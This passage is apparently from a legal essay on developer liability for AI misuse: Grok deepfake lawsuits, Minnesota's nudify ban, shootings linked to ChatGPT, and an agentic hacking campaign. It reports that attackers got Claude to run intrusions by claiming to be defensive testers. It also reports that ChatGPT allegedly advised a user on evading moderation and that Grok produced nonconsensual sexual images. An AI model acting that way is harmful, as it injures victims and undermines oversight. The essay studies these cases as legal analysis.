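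A group of women has brought a proposed class action against xAI in California federal court. In separate rulings, the court let them keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*) and refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling addressed whether xAI is liable. A newer class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images Grok produces (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

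Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November 2026. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. These claims concern the companies' own statements and product, so the states can avoid the dispute over secondary liability.

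An intent rule would usually protect a general-purpose tool, but it might not protect Grok. The states allege that it had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Virginia also alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such images. Together with Musk's posts, these allegations begin to resemble the evidence in *Grokster*. xAI can answer that its terms expressly forbid undressing real people, and that a joke about oneself does not invite anyone to undress a stranger. A claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, as the one against MiniMax did, but the result at trial is hard to predict.

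The knowledge rule fits this case better than it fits most misuse of chatbots. Grok replied in public, so a victim could see the picture and the account that had asked for it, and could report both. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, says she reported both in early January after Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab. Her lawsuit alleges that the images were "just hidden" from her while everyone else could still see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If she proves this, xAI knew about specific images and kept displaying them. She would still have no claim under this rule for what happened before she reported them, because news reports about large numbers of images gave xAI only general knowledge.

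A rule based on control and profit would also cover those earlier images. xAI ran the model and could have refused any request. The growth that Musk praised might show a financial interest, much as Napster's growing user base did, if the plaintiffs can prove that people joined X or stayed for this feature.

A negligence claim would also cover the first image. In another suit, a girl from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph of her, and that he chose Grok because other models were more restrictive. If competitors' models refused such requests, a safer design was practical. Thousands of requests based on one child's photograph should also have been easy to notice. Most of the adult victims would face the usual limits on claims for emotional harm.

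In July 2026 xAI sued a user in Texas, accusing him of making sexual images of adults and children with Grok. xAI's terms of service require users to cover losses they cause the company, so it wants him to pay for the claims his victims bring against it. xAI seems unlikely to recover much, because few individuals could pay such claims.

xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures suggest that it can find many offenders afterwards, but not how many requests it should have refused beforehand.

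### Minnesota's law

Minnesota has moved closest to strict liability. Since 1 August 2026, it has banned services that let people "nudify" pictures, with a penalty of $500,000 for each access, download or use. xAI complains of "strict liability and no safe harbor" and calculates that a company whose users made 100,000 of these images would owe $50 billion.

xAI asked a federal court to block the law three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. On 4 September he also refused a longer injunction, because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported. He has not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

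The main objection is that the law covers too much. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is not limited to images made without consent, so it could penalise a service for letting someone edit a picture of himself. xAI adds that it might cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and a satirical image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an early version of the bill but thinks the final one fails to balance free speech against the interests of victims. The legislature could have followed the state's law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020 partly because it required a lack of consent.

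This objection is persuasive, but an exception for consent would be hard to apply because a service cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed. The statute could protect a service that makes a reasonable check, such as matching the photograph to a live picture of the user. People could then still alter their own pictures.

One user who made 7,000 images could expose a company to $3.5 billion in penalties, far more than most victims could claim as damages. xAI told the court that it would have to restrict its image editor, but two days after the law took effect, Techdirt had found no announcement of any change.

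### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. Victims have sued OpenAI. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reported one survivor's federal suit in August. OpenAI says it could not have known what the accused man planned.

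Florida's civil suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, failed to address internal warnings and deceived parents (State AG Report, *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*). In September the state used that suit to seek a halt to OpenAI's development of new models (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In April 2026, prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting after reading the accused man's chats.

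The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants a new law. "AI is not a silent tool," he said in a statement reproduced in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026). His proposal would impose criminal penalties on companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal would include companies with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could order fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, or suspend the company's business in Florida. Uthmeier announced the plan in September without a full text, and the next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

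Whether a company could be convicted depends largely on how the bill describes its part in the crime. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that the bill would cover products that "aid or abet" criminal activity. If those words keep their usual meaning and apply to the company, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to help, and few cases would succeed. If prosecutors only had to prove that the chatbot helped with the crime, a careful developer could be convicted of a crime it knew nothing about. The word "distribute" might also cover a website that hosts open-weight models for download.

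### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI had a warning about the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before the attack. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it and closed the account. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

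The reasons for that decision are disputed. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

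The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT did. The magazine Mother Jones reported that it had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) recounts OpenAI's claim that she disliked the newer version, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

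The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. But if many of them came after she opened the second account, they also gave OpenAI a reason to notice her again.

Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more suits in September. British Columbia's premier said the September suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued in October. OpenAI argues that any case belongs in British Columbia, not California (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

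OpenAI also argues in its motion that it had no legal duty to tell the police. The motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the argument.

### When knowledge should create a duty to warn

In its motion, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her.

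California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or should know by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

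The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist is trained to judge people and may talk to one patient for months. OpenAI has no such relationship with a user whose conversations no employee has read, so its argument is convincing for almost all users. It is less convincing once trained staff have read a conversation and debated whether to call the police, because they may then know more about the danger than anyone else.

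The requirement of an identifiable victim helps OpenAI more. Public reports about the first account describe scenarios involving gun violence but don't mention a threat against a named person or school. Even a therapist might not have been liable on those facts. The result would be different if a user had named his former wife and described how he would get into her house.

False alarms are the main reason to keep the duty narrow. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 users a year to the police and 20 of them intend violence. The other 980 may have been writing fiction, making dark jokes or describing their own despair. A visit from armed officers could do some of them serious harm, and other people might stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts even when a chatbot would have urged them to get help.

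A reasonable rule would require a company to report a conversation to the police only after someone at the company has reviewed it and found a serious threat that the police could act on. A target, a date or an attempt to obtain a weapon would count in favour of reporting. OpenAI says it already notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others. "Imminent" may be too strict a condition, since someone can plan an attack for months.

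Like the knowledge rule, such a duty would give companies a reason not to look. One solution is a statute that requires companies to investigate serious warning signs and protects those that report in good faith. American law already requires online services to report child abuse images they find, although it does not require them to search. A report can still fail if it leaves out what the police need. The girl from Wyoming alleges that xAI reported her stepfather's activity but sent only the original photograph, then did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his IP address.

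### The shootings under the five rules

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The aiding and abetting claim looks weak under any version of the intent rule. *Taamneh* requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and a company that closed the shooter's account did not set out to help her.

The marketplace version of the knowledge rule also favours OpenAI, because it closed her account in June 2025, as eBay did with known counterfeiters. OpenAI would be liable only if it had reason to know about the second account. But closing an account takes away a counterfeiter's place to sell, while a person planning a shooting can continue without a chatbot. A duty to warn therefore goes beyond anything in the marketplace cases.

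A claim based on control and profit would fail because OpenAI earned little or nothing from the violence itself, and there is no sign that people subscribe to ChatGPT to plan shootings.

Negligence gives the victims their best chance. They could argue that OpenAI should have told the police, kept the shooter from opening another account or made ChatGPT refuse more requests. They would then have to prove that one of these steps would probably have prevented the shooting. That would be hard to prove for a warning to the police eight months earlier, since they might have spoken to her and left. OpenAI's evidence that she largely stopped using ChatGPT makes it harder to blame the later conversations.

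In the Florida State University case, the result depends more on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has a strong defence if they contained only facts from public sources, but a much weaker one if the accused man revealed his plan and ChatGPT helped him improve it.

Under general strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay for either shooting if ChatGPT had contributed enough to it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not cover eight deaths unless other deaths brought the developer's total for the year to 100.

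### A hacking campaign with an AI agent

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group had set up its model Claude as an agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the group worked for the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude did most of the work, while the group made a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, and told the affected organisations.

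Such a case raises the question of who the direct wrongdoer is when software carries out most of the intrusion. A Ninth Circuit ruling in August 2026 partly answers this question. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity let users continue using it there and got around Amazon's attempts to block it. A trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

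The Ninth Circuit rejected that injunction. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Techdirt reads the ruling to mean that the user, not the assistant or the company that built it, accessed Amazon's computers.

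On this reasoning, a hacker cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the work to an agent. His victims would find it difficult to argue that the developer was the hacker, so they would need another basis for suing it. They cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design, but they can still try an ordinary negligence claim under state law. The ruling is less helpful when a user gives an agent a harmless task and it breaks into a computer on its own, because there may be no person who intended the access.

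Anthropic would not be liable for the 2025 campaign under an intent rule. It would probably not be liable under a knowledge rule either, since it closed the accounts as it found them. A developer might want to leave an account open for a few days to learn more about an operation. A court could accept a short delay if the developer warned the targets, but another victim might lose its data in the meantime.

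The control and profit rule would be harsher on the developer. An agent can make thousands of requests during one intrusion, and a developer that charges by the token earns money from each. The developer could therefore be liable for a campaign that it uncovered and stopped. Under negligence, the victims would have to show that believing the operators' story about defensive tests was careless. Checking the identity of anyone who wants help breaking into networks would be a plausible precaution, but a state-backed group might have forged the documents. The victims' losses would also be mostly financial, and many negligence claims do not cover financial losses.

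Suppose the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer would not have seen the group's activity or earned anything from it, so the knowledge and control rules would not apply. A negligence claim could concern only the precautions the developer took before release. The developer could reply that the group would otherwise have used another open-weight model.

Strict liability could still make the developer pay, but the victims would have to prove which model the group had used. They might be able to prove this from the logs if the model was hosted. With an open-weight model, the best evidence would probably be on the hackers' computers, which the victims are unlikely to see.

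The table shows the likely result for each kind of harm under each rule, assuming the plaintiffs can prove the facts they allege.

| Case | Intent | Knowledge | Control and profit | Reasonable care | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with Grok | Possibly liable, because of how Musk and xAI promoted it | Liable for what continued after a specific complaint | Probably liable, if the feature attracted users | Probably liable, where the law compensates distress | Liable, however careful xAI was |
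| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Not liable | Not liable, unless OpenAI had reason to know of the second account | Not liable, because it had no direct profit | Uncertain, because of the duty to warn and causation | Liable if ChatGPT contributed enough |
| Florida State University shooting | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable, because it had no direct profit | Uncertain, depending on what ChatGPT told him | Liable if ChatGPT contributed enough |
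| Hacking with a hosted model | Not liable | Not liable if the developer acts promptly | Probably liable if it charges by the token | Liable if it should have checked the users' story | Liable |
| Hacking with an open-weight model | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only for carelessness before or at release | Liable if the victim can identify the model |
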